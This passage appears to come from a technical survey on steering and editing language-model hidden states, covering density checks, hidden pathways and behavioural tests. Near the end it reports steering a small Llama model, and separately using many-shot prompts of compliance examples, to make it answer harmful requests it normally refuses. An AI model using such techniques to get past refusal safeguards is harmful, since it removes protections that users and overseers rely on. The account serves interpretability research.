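- For a difference-of-averages vector, each of the two groups of prompts must contain at least two prompts, and the prompts must not all have the same length.
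- Within each group, there must be no position at which every prompt has the same token.

Mishra and colleagues write that the last two conditions hold for all practical groups of prompts. Taken literally, the last condition fails for chat models, because their prompts all begin with the same special token. The proof can probably be repaired, since it only needs one set of weights for which the states differ.

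They also prove that a vector designed to make one steered state match a natural one will almost surely not produce a match at the next token. But the theory assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't establish how close a natural state might be to the steered one. It therefore can't show which edits are more realistic, because its conclusion is the same for a barely visible edit and a destructive one.

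Their experiments give more evidence about distance. In three small chat models, they searched for a prompt that reproduced a given set of states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. The search recovered the prompt from natural states but failed at the first token for steered states. When they instead chose the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths.

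In the Gaussian example, two unrelated states are about 90 units apart, so an edit that moves a state 5 or even 32 units still leaves it much closer to its starting point than to any other state. A high likelihood after an edit may therefore mainly reflect how ordinary the original state was.

### When an unusual state changes the conclusion

An edit can move a hidden state outside the natural distribution without invalidating the experiment. Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural states for three common methods, including adding a difference of averages in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With all three, edited states were further from natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because the harm depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

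Suppose the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, and the edit includes a component v for which Wv = 0. This component does not change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. But if real states never vary in that direction, v will still greatly lower the likelihood that a density model assigns to the edited state. A low likelihood can therefore be a false alarm in an experiment about the network's output.

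Harmful cases can look like successful experiments. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which each hidden state has four entries and feeds three units. The units can't go below zero, and the circuit reports class A when their sum is positive. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting B's average from A's gives the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which they add to each B state:

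| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both natural B states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first edit turns B into A only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The experiment still seems to confirm that the vector carries the class, because both edits turn B into A.

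A density score would hardly distinguish the two edited states, though only one of them uses the hidden pathway. Both are 0.87 units from the nearest natural state, and a mixture with an equally narrow Gaussian on each of the four natural states gives them log-likelihoods within about 0.3 nats of each other. Likelihood depends on where a state lies among real states, so it doesn't measure what later layers do with the state, which determines the harm.

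A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a third class, C, and a context signal. After the first edit, the answer is A when the signal is weak but becomes C when the signal exceeds 0.75. With any natural state, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 to change the answer to C. Tests with a weak signal would miss this problem.

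One proposed test gives an approximate check for whether an edit is harmful. It finds the edited state's nearest natural neighbours, fits a flat surface through them with principal component analysis, and isolates the part of the edit that sticks out from this surface. That part counts as harmless if adding it to natural states leaves the network's output unchanged. The test checks for harm, which likelihood can't do, but it can still miss effects that appear only in contexts the researcher hasn't tried.

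Some evidence suggests that distance from natural states matters in practice. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues learned which directions of a small network's states carried each variable, then tested those directions on held-out classes. Edits that had moved states further from the natural distribution in training tended to transfer worse, and this distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. The task had only two meaningful dimensions, so the link may be weaker in a language model.

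### Using the density to choose an edit

A researcher can require an edited state to have a high density instead of scoring it afterwards. This idea comes from work on counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would change a classifier's decision, such as getting a loan application approved. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) uses Gaussian mixtures to require the changed input to have a minimum density.

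Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, replaced the mixture with a flow. Starting from an input x₀, they look for the x′ that minimizes

d(x₀, x′) + λ · [max(0.5 + ε − P(y′ | x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0)]

The first term is the distance moved. The second term is positive until the classifier gives the desired class y′ a probability just above one half. The third term is positive until the density reaches the threshold δ, which is the median density of the training data. With λ = 100 and a logistic regression classifier, at least 99% of the results met the density threshold on each of seven tabular datasets.

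Some of these results look doubtful when checked with a separate outlier score, the local outlier factor. It compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours, and it is close to 1 for normal points. On a credit dataset with 23 features, inputs from the flow method had the highest average log-density, but their average outlier factor was about 65 million. A method that recombines features of real examples had a factor of 1.1, although only 54% of its results met the density threshold. Methods without a density constraint also had enormous factors on this dataset, so the constraint may not be the cause. Duplicate rows in the data could produce such values. Still, meeting the density threshold clearly didn't guarantee a normal outlier factor.

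The median is also an awkward threshold for hidden states. Half of all real states lie below it, so the search would alter many states even if they needed no concept edit.

More seriously, an optimizer can satisfy the density constraint without making the edit more realistic. In the Gaussian example, a steering vector of length 5 lowers the log-likelihood by 12.5 nats on average. Moving the edited state 0.2 units towards the mean restores the original score and keeps 99.7% of the steering vector. A two-sided test wouldn't detect this either, because the percentile also returns to its original value. This happens even with a perfect density model, because the score is a single number and thousands of very different changes affect it in the same way.

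The optimizer can also exploit errors in the density model. A search over hidden states could find some as strange as the cartoons that Karczewski and colleagues found at high density, and nobody would notice the strangeness by looking at the vectors.

Two other methods use gradients in a similar way. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Shao and Kersting, 2022) takes one step that changes the predicted class and another that raises the density. For bird photographs, it applies these steps to the internal features of an image classifier, which is close to a concept edit. The same model supplies the class prediction and the density, so one mistake could affect both steps. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) uses gradients to move hidden states toward lower values of a learned energy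 function and interprets low energy as high probability. This is the probability that a state belongs to a desirable class, so a high-probability state could still be unrealistic.

Anyone who optimizes an edit against one density model should judge the result with another that the optimizer never used. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) takes a related precaution with classifiers by training a flow on how far several of them agree and requiring high density at every permitted level of agreement. For hidden states, replacing the classifiers with several separately trained probes could make it harder for an edit to exploit the quirks of any one probe.

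### Checking the network's behaviour

A likelihood score doesn't measure what the network does with an edited state, so behavioural tests are also needed. One test is to measure the intended effect and general competence separately at several edit strengths. *Why Steering Works* (2026) does this, and its model assumes that competence falls because edited states leave the region of natural activations. Plotting likelihood against competence over the same strengths would help test that assumption.

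The full set of next-token probabilities is more informative than the most likely word for checking whether an edit had its intended effect. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) edited states that represent the mean of a distribution and compared the resulting predictions with the target distribution. Moving states along a straight line pushed the predictions far from the target, while moving them along the curve on which natural states lie kept the predictions much closer. For a concept such as sycophancy, one could compare the edited model's predictions with those the unedited model makes when a prompt asks for the same behaviour. If the two differ greatly, the edit is doing something besides adding the concept.

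A test of general competence should use text unrelated to the concept. One can apply the edit while the model processes ordinary documents and measure how much worse it predicts the next word, as Luo and colleagues did with their reconstructed activations. The edit should also be tested in many contexts, because a hidden pathway may affect only a few. Grant and colleagues recommend looking for units that switch on only after an edit. In a network without ReLU units, one can instead count the units whose values fall outside the range seen in unedited runs.

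Matching behaviour doesn't prove that the internal states match. Mishra and colleagues steered a small Llama model to answer harmful requests that it normally refuses. They also got it to comply without steering by putting 32 or 64 examples of compliance in the prompt. As they added examples, the model refused less often, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones. Someone who looked only at the answers could have concluded that the prompt and the steering vector worked the same way.
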